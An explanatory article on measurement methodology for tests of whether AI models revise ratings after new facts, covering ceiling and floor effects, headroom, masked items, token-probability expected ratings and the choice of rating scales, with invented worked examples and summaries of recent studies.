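# Ceiling and floor effects in tests of whether AI models update their judgments on new facts

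## What a judgment-update test measures and what happens at the end of the scale

A judgment-update test checks whether an AI model changes its assessment of a case when the facts change. The tester describes a case and asks the model for a judgment, then adds or alters a fact, asks again and compares the two answers. For example, a model might rate how wrong it is for a driver to read a text message at the wheel, on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). The tester then adds that the driver hit and injured a cyclist, and asks for a second rating. Researchers have built such tests for forecasts of world events, estimates of medical risk, moral dilemmas and verdicts on whether a text is safe.

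The model's answer before the new fact is its baseline, and its answer afterward minus the baseline is the change score. To call a change right or wrong, the tester also needs an expected direction, which is the way the answer should move if the model takes the new fact into account correctly. In the driving case, most testers would expect the rating to rise. But some philosophers hold that an unlucky outcome makes an act no worse, and a tester who agrees with them should expect no change. The expected direction therefore has to come from a source other than the model being tested. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then made small edits to the claims. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict, because a model that set the expected directions would be tested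 against its own judgments.

### Three common scores

The simplest score is the mean change, the average of the change scores over all items. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used it on 302 moral dilemmas, each a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. They altered details of each dilemma (for instance, strangers in danger became family members) and posed every version 60 times. Their change score is the share of rule-breaking choices after the alteration minus the share before it. For most of the 22 models tested, the mean change was between 5 and 15 percentage points.

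A tester can also measure the share of items on which the verdict flips. Sauter and Schirmer count a flip when the probability of the rule-breaking choice crosses one half. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a study of models that judge whether prompts are safe, similarly defines sensitivity as the likelihood that a judge changes its prediction when it receives additional context. Counting flips suits yes-or-no verdicts, but it ignores how far the probability moved. A move from 0.48 to 0.52 counts even though a much larger move from 0.10 to 0.45 does not.

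When evidence comes in stages, testers can measure updating as a slope. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models forecasting questions at four levels of context, from none to a full briefing. They reversed the forecasts for events that did not happen, so that a higher number always means a forecast closer to the truth. They then fitted a straight line through the four values, whose slope is the model's typical gain per level of evidence.

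### A short example: EvolveCast

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a test built from questions on Metaculus, a website where people post probability estimates for future events. Each of its 1,613 items pairs a yes-or-no question with a news report. The model states its confidence on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), first after seeing the question alone and again after seeing it with the report.

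The expected direction comes from the Metaculus crowd. If the crowd's combined forecast rose over the same period, the model's should rise too. Yuan and colleagues chose the crowd over the eventual outcome because unlikely events sometimes happen, and a forecaster who gave one a low probability made no mistake. They label each change Up, Down or Still, count how often the model's label matches the crowd's, and compare the sizes of the two changes.

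The six small open models in the study matched the crowd's label on only 22% to 35% of items. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often update in the right direction but by much too little. The evidence that they get the direction right comes mainly from a variant of the test, in which the researchers dropped the two confidence ratings and asked only whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither. Agreement then rose from 35% to 47% for one of the larger models and from 34% to 49% for another.

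Yuan and colleagues attribute the direct question's much better performance to noise, since the difference between two unreliable estimates can hide a clear direction. The end of the scale may also contribute. A model that answers 10 before the news cannot answer 11 after it, so the comparison yields Still however favorable the news is, whereas the direct question leaves Up available. The two explanations would produce different patterns. If the end of the scale were responsible, the improvement should be concentrated in items where the first answer was already 1 or 10.

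### Endpoints, headroom and the latent judgment

An endpoint is the lowest or highest answer a scale allows, and headroom is the distance from the baseline to the endpoint in the expected direction. On the 1-to-7 scale, a baseline of 5 leaves a headroom of 2 if the new fact should raise the rating and 4 if the fact should lower it. Because headroom depends on the baseline and the expected direction, the same dilemma can leave plenty of room for one model and none for another. A tester can often create room by choosing a fact that should move the rating the other way.

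When answers cluster at the highest point of a scale, the scale cannot show differences beyond that point. This is a ceiling effect, and the same problem at the lowest point is a floor effect. Both terms long predate language models. *German validation of three ethics questionnaires* uses them for human respondents whose scores cluster at the extremes. *The Harris hip score*, a review of a scoring system for hip patients, describes how a patient measured repeatedly may keep improving without any change in the score.

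Moral ratings by AI models can show the same pattern in an extreme form. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) had two models rate ten kinds of act from 0 to 100 after a conversation that implied the user's profession. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave killing an average rating of 99.5, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, while its average rating for breaking the law varied by 21.7 points depending on the profession. A detail that makes a killing worse could raise killing's average rating by only half a point, so these figures are not good evidence that the model's view of killing is more than forty times as firm as its view of breaking the law. Extreme ratings also occur on other moral questions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reports two models whose usual answer was at an endpoint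 of the scale in more than 60% of moral dilemmas.

We can describe what the scale hides by assuming that behind each recorded answer is a latent judgment, which may fall outside the scale. Models with latent judgments of 7.4 and 9 would both answer 7. This is an assumption, and a model that outputs a 7 may hold no further position at all, but there is some evidence that the recorded answer leaves information out. For most of their models, Wang and Koch recorded the probability of each of the seven possible digits as well as the most likely one, so that they could detect shifts in preference that leave the top answer unchanged. The same recorded 7 can therefore come from quite different states of the model. This doesn't show that the hidden scale continues past 7 in equal steps, and any method that relies on equal steps needs a separate justification for them.

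### Items that cannot move and items that do not seem to

An item is infeasible for a given model when it has no headroom for a correct update. Suppose the model rates the texting driver at 7, the top of the scale, before it learns about the cyclist. The injury should raise the rating, but the second answer will be 7 whether the model took the injury into account or ignored it. A tester can easily identify infeasible items from the baseline and the expected direction alone. They are very common on a yes-or-no scale because both possible answers are endpoints. For example, a judge that already calls a prompt unsafe cannot change its answer to reflect a fact that makes the prompt more dangerous.

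A masked item is harder to spot. The expected direction points back into the scale, so there seems to be ample room for the answer to move, but the latent judgment is so far beyond the endpoint that a moderate shift does not show. Suppose the latent judgment is 9 on the same scale, which the model reports as 7. The tester adds a mitigating fact, for instance that the message was an emergency alert, and the latent judgment falls by 1.5 to 7.5. The model still answers 7. Since the recorded answer could have fallen by up to six points but did not move, the model appears not to have updated on the new fact.

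Masking can occur on probability scales too. In Sauter and Schirmer's design, a model that never picks the rule-breaking option in 60 attempts has a recorded baseline of zero, which leaves the entire scale for its score to rise. Suppose the true probability is one in ten thousand and the altered fact raises it to one in two hundred, a fiftyfold increase. Another 60 attempts would produce no rule-breaking choice about three times out of four. In those cases the change score would be zero, and the tester could not tell from the baseline or the headroom that the test had missed a change.

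### Two models with the same shift

An invented example shows the effect on a comparison between models. Suppose that Model A and Model B rate five acts from 1 to 7, and that a new fact about each act should make it seem worse. Each fact shifts both models' latent judgments by +2. For simplicity, assume that each latent judgment starts at the recorded baseline.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
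| Baselines | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 |
| Latent judgments after the new fact | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 |
| Recorded second answers | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Change scores | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean change | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Model A appears three and a half times as responsive as Model B, but the two are equally responsive and differ only in where they started. Counting changed answers also gives a misleading comparison, because Model A changes four of its five answers and Model B changes two. A larger sample would not help. With five thousand items in the same proportions, the means would still be 1.4 and 0.4, and the tester would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

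If the new facts were mitigating and the latent shift were −2, every item would have room on the scale for the full shift, and both models would score exactly −2. The two models' ranking therefore depends on the test's mix of aggravating and mitigating facts, which the test's author usually chose for other reasons.

Slopes have the same weakness. Jenkins and Cardei calculated that with four levels of evidence, and if the forecasts never move away from the truth, the slope cannot exceed 0.4 times the distance between the baseline and 1. A model that starts at 0.5 can reach a slope of 0.2 per level by staying at 0.5 for two levels and then jumping to 1, while a model that starts at 0.9 can reach at most 0.04. The second model started closer to the truth, but it must show the smaller slope whenever the first model's slope exceeds 0.04, a fifth of its maximum. Only 34% of the trajectories for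 single questions never moved away from the truth, and Jenkins and Cardei apply the limit to each model's average instead.

Unequal room on the scale can also distort a comparison within a single model. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked a model for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They held the model's earlier estimate fixed and supplied breathing measurements that were worse or better by matched amounts. Worse measurements moved the estimate 4.8 percentage points more than better ones when the evidence was subtle, and 19.7 points more when it was strong. Zeng and Zhang then divided each change by the room available in its direction, a form of normalized gain. After this adjustment, better measurements had slightly more effect when the evidence was subtle, but worse measurements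 still had more effect when it was strong, so the scale alone did not explain the model's stronger reaction to bad news.

How much the endpoints distort results varies from test to test. Sauter and Schirmer found that models that seldom broke the rules at baseline shifted, on average, about as much as models that often broke them. Most of their models started in the lower half of the scale and moved upward, away from the nearer endpoint, so few dilemmas are likely to have been infeasible. This suggests that the endpoints did little to distort the study's averages, but they could still have masked shifts on individual dilemmas.

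### Why the error matters in both directions

Model B shows how a responsive model can appear rigid. A developer who relied on the mean change might choose Model A instead, or might train Model B to make larger changes to its judgments in response to new facts, which would damage judgments that were already sound.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a rigid model. Suppose Model C has the same baselines as Model B (6, 6, 7, 7, 7) but ignores every new fact and repeats its first answers. The two models produce identical records on the three items that start at 7. A tester who checks only whether the second answers are correct will give Model C full marks on those items, since 7 is the right answer after the new fact.

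Tests of stability make this mistake more likely, because a model that never changes its verdict does extremely well on them. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that returns the same verdict whatever it reads. It scores a perfect 1 for keeping its verdict when an edit is unimportant, and 0 for changing it when an edit matters. The seven real judges they tested showed the same tendency. Compared at a similar level of stability, these judges kept their verdicts on about 95% of the unimportant edits but changed them on only 32% of the important ones.

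Only the two items that start at 6 can separate Model B from Model C. On each, Model B moves up one point and Model C does not move, so the comparison depends on two one-point differences even though the test has five items. Random variation of one point in each of those answers would be enough to erase both differences.

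## Finding the items that cannot move

A tester can find the infeasible items before adding any facts. The tester fixes the expected direction of every fact, samples each model's baseline repeatedly, computes the headroom for every model and item, and then tabulates the share of items that are infeasible or close to it. The directions have to be fixed first because a tester who already knows that a model stayed at 7 may decide that the fact was unimportant and count an infeasible item as a correct answer.

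### Fixing the expected direction

Chen and colleagues used an unusually careful procedure to test AI judges on scientific claims. One model wrote small edits that made a claim stronger, for instance by deleting "may" or widening the population. A model from a second family checked that the facts were unchanged and that the edit was of the intended kind. Three paid annotators then set the direction by choosing which version, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed, and they had to quote the words responsible. They saw both versions in random order next to the evidence, without knowing which one was edited or how any model had judged them.

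The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict, those for which most annotators chose the intended direction. They kept only 26 of the 45 edits that restated a single observation as a standing property. Annotators agreed with each other about as often on these edits as on the others, but they agreed that many of them changed nothing. Without this step, the researchers would have counted it as a failure when a judge correctly left its verdict unchanged on those items.

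Items whose expected result is "no change" need the same check. Chen and colleagues also wrote 190 edits that should not have changed the verdict, but kept only 96. Before collecting any labels, they had decided to drop every type of edit on which the annotators' average pairwise agreement was below 0.75. Two types that lengthened the text fell below this threshold, partly because the annotators disagreed about whether describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims.

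An earlier version of the procedure shows why a model should not set the direction. It kept an edit only if the checking model judged that the claim had become broader, and it rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more confident. In a later count, the checking model detected 24% of the edits that broadened a claim and 9% of those that made it more confident. A test built with this filter would have contained mostly changes that models detect easily.

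Labels that come with an existing dataset also need a spot check. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured probability updates with a dataset of facts people had written to strengthen or weaken a hypothesis. Jhang judged 20 of these facts without seeing the labels and agreed with 17 of the labels. Of the other three facts, Jhang thought two had no effect and one had the opposite effect. A wrong label also makes the headroom calculation wrong.

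### Sampling the baseline

A baseline needs more than one answer per item. Chen and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which should make a model's output most repeatable, and then asked for some of the grades again. The least consistent judge gave the same grade 41% of the time, and the most consistent always did.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. Wang and Koch reworded 16 of their moral dilemmas in two ways and asked five models for new ratings. The most likely answer was the same under all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. A tester should therefore repeat the question both verbatim and in other words.

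The number of repetitions needed depends on how sure the tester must be that a model is at an endpoint. If a model answers 7 in all *n* samples, the 95% upper limit on its probability of giving some other answer is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 14% for 20 samples and just under 10% for 30. If the provider reveals token probabilities, a single call gives the whole distribution of answers for one wording. Wang and Koch could do this for seven of their eight models. For the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they drew 20 samples per question.

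The samples used to classify an item should be separate from those used to compute its change score, because selecting items on a noisy baseline biases the measured change.

### Computing and tabulating headroom

With repeated samples, the tester measures headroom from the average rating. Suppose a model answers 7 in 18 of 20 samples and 6 in the other two. Its average is 6.9, so the item is not strictly infeasible, but a fact that should raise the rating has only 0.1 points of headroom.

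The table therefore needs a second category for items whose headroom is smaller than the shift the tester hopes to detect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the tester could instead follow Jhang, who counts any answer of 5 or lower, or 95 or higher, as an endpoint answer. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so the tester should choose it before looking at the second answers.

Applied to the two invented models of the previous section, whose ratings should all rise by two points, the check gives this result:

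| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 |
| Headroom | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Infeasible items | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Items with headroom below 2 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

For Model B, no item could show a full two-point shift. The tester can know this before running the second half of the test, and can then replace some items or change the scale.

The tester should also count the items that start at one endpoint and should move toward the other. These items have the most headroom but are also the most likely to be masked.

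### How common endpoint baselines are

Wang and Koch posed 78 moral dilemmas, including trolley problems, the allocation of hospital beds and everyday social conflicts, to eight models released from mid-2024 onward. A rating of 1 meant a strong preference for the first option and 7 a strong preference for the second. The baseline was the model's most likely answer.

In the main experiment, Wang and Koch reminded the model of its baseline and added a short argument for a position at the midpoint or on the other side of it, between one and six points away. An argument six points away is possible only if the baseline is 1 or 7, and one five points away only if it is 1, 2, 6 or 7. The numbers of trials in the study's appendix therefore reveal how often each model started at or near an endpoint:

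| Model | Baseline at 1 or 7 | Baseline at 1, 2, 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 of 78 (64%) | 53 (68%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 (63%) | 58 (74%) |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 48 (62%) | 63 (81%) |
| GPT-4o | 38 (49%) | 48 (62%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38 (49%) | 64 (82%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 (42%) | 54 (69%) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 26 (33%) | 48 (62%) |
| Phi-4 | 24 (31%) | 60 (77%) |

These counts match the rates of 63% and 62% that Wang and Koch report for GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max. The rates are high even though Wang and Koch chose dilemmas to produce a spread of baselines.

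The facts the tester adds determine how many of these items would be infeasible in a judgment-update test. If half the facts pointed toward each end of the scale regardless of the baseline, about half of the endpoint items would be infeasible, or 31% of all items for GPT-5.4. If the tester mostly wrote aggravating facts about acts that the model already condemns, nearly all of the endpoint items would be infeasible.

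None of Wang and Koch's trials were infeasible, because they always argued for positions within the scale. But the endpoints limited which distances they could test. From a baseline of 7, the nearest position they argued for was 4, so they could test a one-point distance only from a baseline of 3 or 5. GPT-5.4 had four dilemmas with those baselines and Qwen-3.7-Max had two. Wang and Koch plotted only results based on at least five trials, so neither model has a plotted result for the shortest distance.

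Wang and Koch's main finding is that models move readily toward nearby positions and much less toward distant ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probability of the position argued for rose by 0.39 when it was two points away, 0.11 at three points and almost nothing at four or more. For Qwen-3.7-Max, the increases at two, three and four points were 0.47, 0.34 and 0.16. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and moved most at four points. Wang and Koch also measured the fraction of the distance to the position argued for that the average answer covered. In five of the eight models, this fraction was significantly smaller for positions at least four points away than for those at most two points away. GPT-5.4's, for example, fell from 47% to 13%.

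The arguments contained no new facts, so this is evidence about persuasion rather than updating on facts. But the design shows how endpoints can complicate a result even when every answer has room to move. All the trials at a distance of one or two points started between the endpoints, and all the trials at six points started at an endpoint. If some endpoint answers stand for judgments beyond the end of the scale, the six-point trials would show little movement even if distance made no difference.

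Two results suggest that masking is not the whole explanation. Wang and Koch's regressions include the baseline's distance from the midpoint as a separate factor, which has no consistent effect. The trials at three and four points also cover practically the same dilemmas, so they have the same mix of baselines, yet the increase shrank from three points to four in six of the eight models. Masking could still exaggerate the contrast between the shortest and longest distances.

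### What an endpoint answer can mean

An answer of 7 or 100% has at least three possible readings. The model may hold a judgment that lies beyond the scale. It may have reached a true limit, such as certainty. Or it may hold a judgment slightly inside the scale and round it to the endpoint. A tester can tell the readings apart by changing the scale or by adding a fact that points the other way:

| Check | Judgment beyond the scale | True limit | Rounding |
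|---|---|---|---|
| Finer steps between the same endpoints | Answer stays at the endpoint | Answer stays at the endpoint | Answer moves slightly inside |
| A more extreme endpoint | Answers spread out past the old endpoint | No such endpoint makes sense | Answer stays near the old endpoint |
| A strong contrary fact | Answer moves back into the scale | Answer does not move | Answer moves back into the scale |

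**A judgment beyond the scale.** Suppose a model rates both a killing and a massacre at 7. If it consistently calls the massacre worse when asked to compare the two, the ratings miss that difference. Extending the scale can also reveal such differences. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) proposes this check for gains and losses rated from −50 to +50, where the ratings flatten out for large amounts. The flattening could reflect how the model values large amounts or the limits of the scale. Repeating the ratings on a wider or unbounded scale, and on one whose endpoints correspond to specific outcomes, should help show which. The researchers have not yet run the check.

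A different answer on a wider scale is, by itself, weak evidence of a ceiling. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examines how far a model's score for the same text changes with the rating scale, even after conversion to a common range, and finds that more reasoning can reduce the effect in open models. The evidence is stronger if items that tied at 7 on the old scale now get different scores, in a sensible order that recurs when the tester repeats the question.

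The endpoints of a probability scale are true limits, because no judgment can lie beyond them. The instructions in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), for example, label 0 as "Absolutely no chance" and 100 as "Absolutely certain". If a model is rightly certain, a fact that supports the same conclusion should not move its judgment, so the tester should change the expected direction to "no change".

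Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, provides a test of whether the model is certain. The rule multiplies the odds of a statement by the strength of the evidence. A probability of exactly 1 means infinite odds, which no finite evidence can reduce. A model whose answer falls from 100% to 70% after a contrary fact was therefore not certain in the Bayesian sense.

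The reverse inference is less secure, because weak contrary evidence can leave a rounded answer unchanged. A probability of 99.96% rounds to 100 on a scale of whole percentages. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the statement is false lowers it to 99.6%, which still rounds to 100. The test therefore needs a strong contrary fact.

**Rounding.** Jhang's experiments suggest that the answer format produces some endpoint answers. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them, the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% fell in all 15 model configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. Part of this fall is arithmetic, since four estimates of 100 and one of 80 average below 100 as long as the 80 has any weight. The experiments do not show how much a single answer had been rounded.

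Coarse scales also reduce accuracy. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), smaller response scales increased the models' errors on problems where Bayes' rule gives the correct probability.

A scale can also be coarser in practice than it looks. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes earlier work in which models bunched their ratings on a few preferred values. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that each of their judges gave at least seven different grades, but some had as few as two usable cutoffs between verdicts after the researchers excluded grades that a judge hardly ever used. For such a model, the headroom calculation overstates how well the scale can register a change. If the model only answers 1, 4 or 7, a baseline of 4 has a headroom of 3, but a shift of one point will probably not show.

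Models do not favor endpoints on every task. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that models scoring clock drawings, a common screening test for dementia, gave the most extreme scores too rarely. Endpoint rates from moral dilemmas are therefore a poor guide to other tasks, and a tester has to measure them on the test's own items.

### What a fixed threshold demands

Some tests count a change only if it exceeds a fixed size. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied whether an observer can predict how editing a prompt will affect a model's behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

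From such experiments they built claims that a given edit changes a given behavior. They labeled a claim true if the edit had moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points in either direction, and false if it had moved the rate by at most 15. They left out everything in between. The threshold for a true claim is the same everywhere, but what it requires depends heavily on the baseline:

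| Baseline rate | Rate must fall to | Or rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | impossible | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | impossible |
| 87% | 37% | impossible |
| 100% | 50% | impossible |

To lower a behavior's rate by 50 percentage points, an edit has to halve a behavior that always occurs, remove five-sixths of one that occurs 60% of the time, and eliminate one that occurs half the time. If the behavior occurs less than half the time, even an edit that removes its only cause can't lower the rate by that much.

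Karvonen and colleagues chose a high threshold to limit the influence of chance. With 30 responses before and 30 after the edit, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so chance will very rarely produce a change of 50 points. They also considered only behaviors with a baseline rate of at least 30%. They acknowledge that an edit that eliminates a behavior with a 30% baseline cannot meet the threshold, and they would like to collect more responses so they can include rarer behaviors.

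The gap between the two thresholds prevents the worst error. If a behavior has a baseline rate of 30% to 49%, an edit that eliminates it changes the rate by only 30 to 49 points, so the researchers exclude the claim instead of labeling it false. This keeps the labels sound, but the dataset loses evidence about what causes the less frequent behaviors.

The minimum baseline does not prevent the same problem at the upper end. When a behavior already occurs in 85% of responses or more, no edit can raise its rate by more than 15 points. Suppose someone edited the random-number function to make its parameter names even more misleading. The error rate could rise by at most 13 points from its baseline of 87%, so the claim that the edit changes the behavior would be labeled false however strongly the new names encouraged the mistake. That label is correct about the rate, which is all the claim concerns,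 but it does not show that the new names had no influence on the model.

A judgment-update test with a fixed threshold has the same problem, which the tester can see in advance in the table of headroom. Any item with less headroom than the threshold is certain to fail, so it needs a separate scoring rule.

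## Choosing an answer format that leaves room for change

A tester who finds many items at or near an endpoint can replace the items or ask for the answer in a different form. Take the driver who reads a text message at the wheel, and suppose that a model rates the act at 7 on the 1-to-7 scale. Answer formats differ in what they can still register when the tester then adds a fact:

| Answer format | What it can register from a baseline of 7 | Main weakness |
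|---|---|---|
| Single rating | A fall large enough to reach 6 | Misses smaller falls and every rise |
| Mean of repeated samples | A change in how often the model answers below 7 | Needs many samples |
| Expected rating from token probabilities | The same change, without the sampling error | Unavailable for some models |
| Finer scale | A change smaller than one old step | Models use few of the extra values |
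| Wider scale | A rise past the old endpoint | Scores also shift for unrelated reasons |
| Forced choice between two versions of the case | Which version the model judges worse | Does not show how much worse |
| Direct question about the fact | The direction the model assigns to the fact | The model's own rating may not follow |

### Single ratings and repeated samples

A single rating is the easiest answer to collect, but some models give nearly everything a top score. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of AI judges for research-level mathematics, two Qwen models gave scores mostly near 10 on a 1-to-10 scale, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges with no reference answer for comparison often scored good responses above 8 out of 10 and worse ones only slightly lower.

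Averaging several ratings recovers some of the lost information. At a temperature above zero, a model samples its rating at random from a distribution, and the average of several ratings estimates the mean of that distribution. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses eight ratings per response. With eight ratings on a 1-to-7 scale, the average can change by as little as 0.125 points. But eight ratings will usually miss an answer that the model gives only 2% of the time.

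### Expected ratings from token probabilities

Some providers let the tester read the distribution directly. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The expected rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities. A tester can compute it in five steps:

1. Ask for the rating in a fixed form, such as "Score: 7", and find the position of the digit. This needs care when the model reasons first, because the reasoning may contain other digits. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes a program that looks for the word "Score:" and takes the next valid digit. The researchers checked 100 outputs per judge by hand and found no errors.
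2. Read the log-probabilities of the tokens 1 to 7 at that position and convert them to probabilities. Add together different tokens for the same answer, such as "7" with and without a leading space, as the researchers did in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026). On longer scales, the tester also has to separate an answer of 1 from the first digit of 12.
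3. Add up the probabilities of the seven ratings. A total near 1 means that the model kept to the format. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports one family of models whose total was close to zero, which makes their expected ratings meaningless.
4. Divide each probability by the total, so that the shares sum to 1.
5. Multiply each rating by its share and add the results.

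Suppose that before the model is told about the injured cyclist, it assigns probabilities of 0.057 to a rating of 5, 0.285 to 6 and 0.608 to 7, and almost none to lower ratings. Dividing by their sum, 0.95, gives shares of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.64. After the model is told about the injury, the shares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90.

| Rating | Share before | Rating × share | Share after | Rating × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
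| 5 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 4.48 | 0.90 | 6.30 |
| **Expected rating** | | **6.58** | | **6.89** |

The most likely rating is 7 both times, but the expected rating rises by 0.31. Repeated sampling could find the same rise, though the standard error of the difference is about 0.25 points with eight samples before and eight after, and about 0.10 with fifty each.

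Expected ratings can also expose masked items. If a mitigating fact lowers the share on 7 from 0.98 to 0.75, the most likely answer is still 7, but the expected rating falls.

The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of the tokens that mean "yes" by the total probability of those that mean "yes" or "no". This score may rise from 0.80 to 0.95 even if the judge calls the prompt unsafe both times.

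There is good evidence that these probabilities carry information that the top answer leaves out. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared LLM judges' choices between two texts with human preferences. The mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each text separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs. On those tied pairs, people preferred the text with the higher mean 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

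An expected rating still has an endpoint, so in the example it could have risen by at most 0.42. Log-odds scoring, which a later section covers, deals with part of this problem. It is also unclear whether a larger share on 7 means that the model judges the act to be worse or only that it has become surer that 7 is the right label.

### When token probabilities are missing or uninformative

Providers that report token probabilities often include only the most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, for example, used the top 20 tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned at each position and assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any rating missing from the list. On a short scale, this substitution hardly affects the expected rating, because no missing token can be more likely than the last one on the list. If that token has a probability of 0.0001 and only the rating 7 appears, the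 true expected rating is at most about 0.002 points below 7. The substituted value affects log-odds much more, because they change greatly when a tiny probability becomes ten times smaller. On a scale from 0 to 100, a list of 20 tokens also omits most of the possible answers.

A second problem is that some models put almost all the probability on one answer, particularly after reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on one benchmark was about 10% of the scale's range when the model answered immediately and 4% when it first wrote a short explanation. They suggest that the final probabilities reflect only the one line of reasoning the model has committed to.

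Removing the reasoning would widen the distribution, but it could also change how well the model accounts for the new fact. To test a model that normally reasons, the tester can generate several independent explanations, compute the expected rating after each one and average the results.

If a provider doesn't report probabilities, testers usually sample the model's answers repeatedly instead. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses ten samples at temperature 1 for such models. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) examines another option, asking the model to state a percentage for each possible score. Those percentages are also written answers, so a model that rounds its ratings may round them too. A tester should compare the percentages with repeated samples on a few items before relying on them.

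### Finer and wider scales

Replacing a seven-point scale with a hundred-point one may not keep answers away from the endpoints, because models leave most of a long scale unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, although it was right on only 79% of those.

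Dai and Wang also raised the lower limit of the scale from 0 to 60, but answers stayed clustered near the top. A tester who widens a scale should check that the model uses the new values. It may help to tie the new endpoint to a case more extreme than any in the test, such as a deliberate mass killing in a test about traffic offenses.

A finer scale is more useful when the tester also reads the probabilities the model gives each score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi increased their scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%. But when they used the mean of each distribution, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, the finer scale reduced ties from 16% to 3%.

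Studies published in 2026 disagree about which scale is best:

- **0 to 20.** Dai and Wang measured how well stated confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its accuracy on the questions. All the models did better on this scale than on 0 to 100, and the 0-to-5 scale was too coarse.
- **0 to 5.** Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the average ratings of six models with those of twelve people on 150 items. Agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on this scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.
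- **0 to 1 or 0 to 100.** Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, the average distance from human ratings was 0.44 points for these two scales and 0.55 for the coarser ones.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could be as precise on 0 to 5 as on 0 to 100, and their study tests the effect of the scale's range more than the number of steps. Stating confidence in an answer is also a different task from rating a text. None of the three studies added a fact and measured whether the rating moved, so they are weak evidence about which scale leaves the most room for an update. A small trial on the tester's own items would be better evidence.

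The studies agree more clearly that scales are not interchangeable. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, changing one feature of the scale moved scores by an average of about a tenth of the range and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category (low, middle or high). On a 1-to-7 scale, a tenth of the range is 0.6 points, which is larger than many of the updates a tester might hope to detect. Detailed scoring instructions did not reduce the effect, so a tester needs to use the same scale before and after the new fact.

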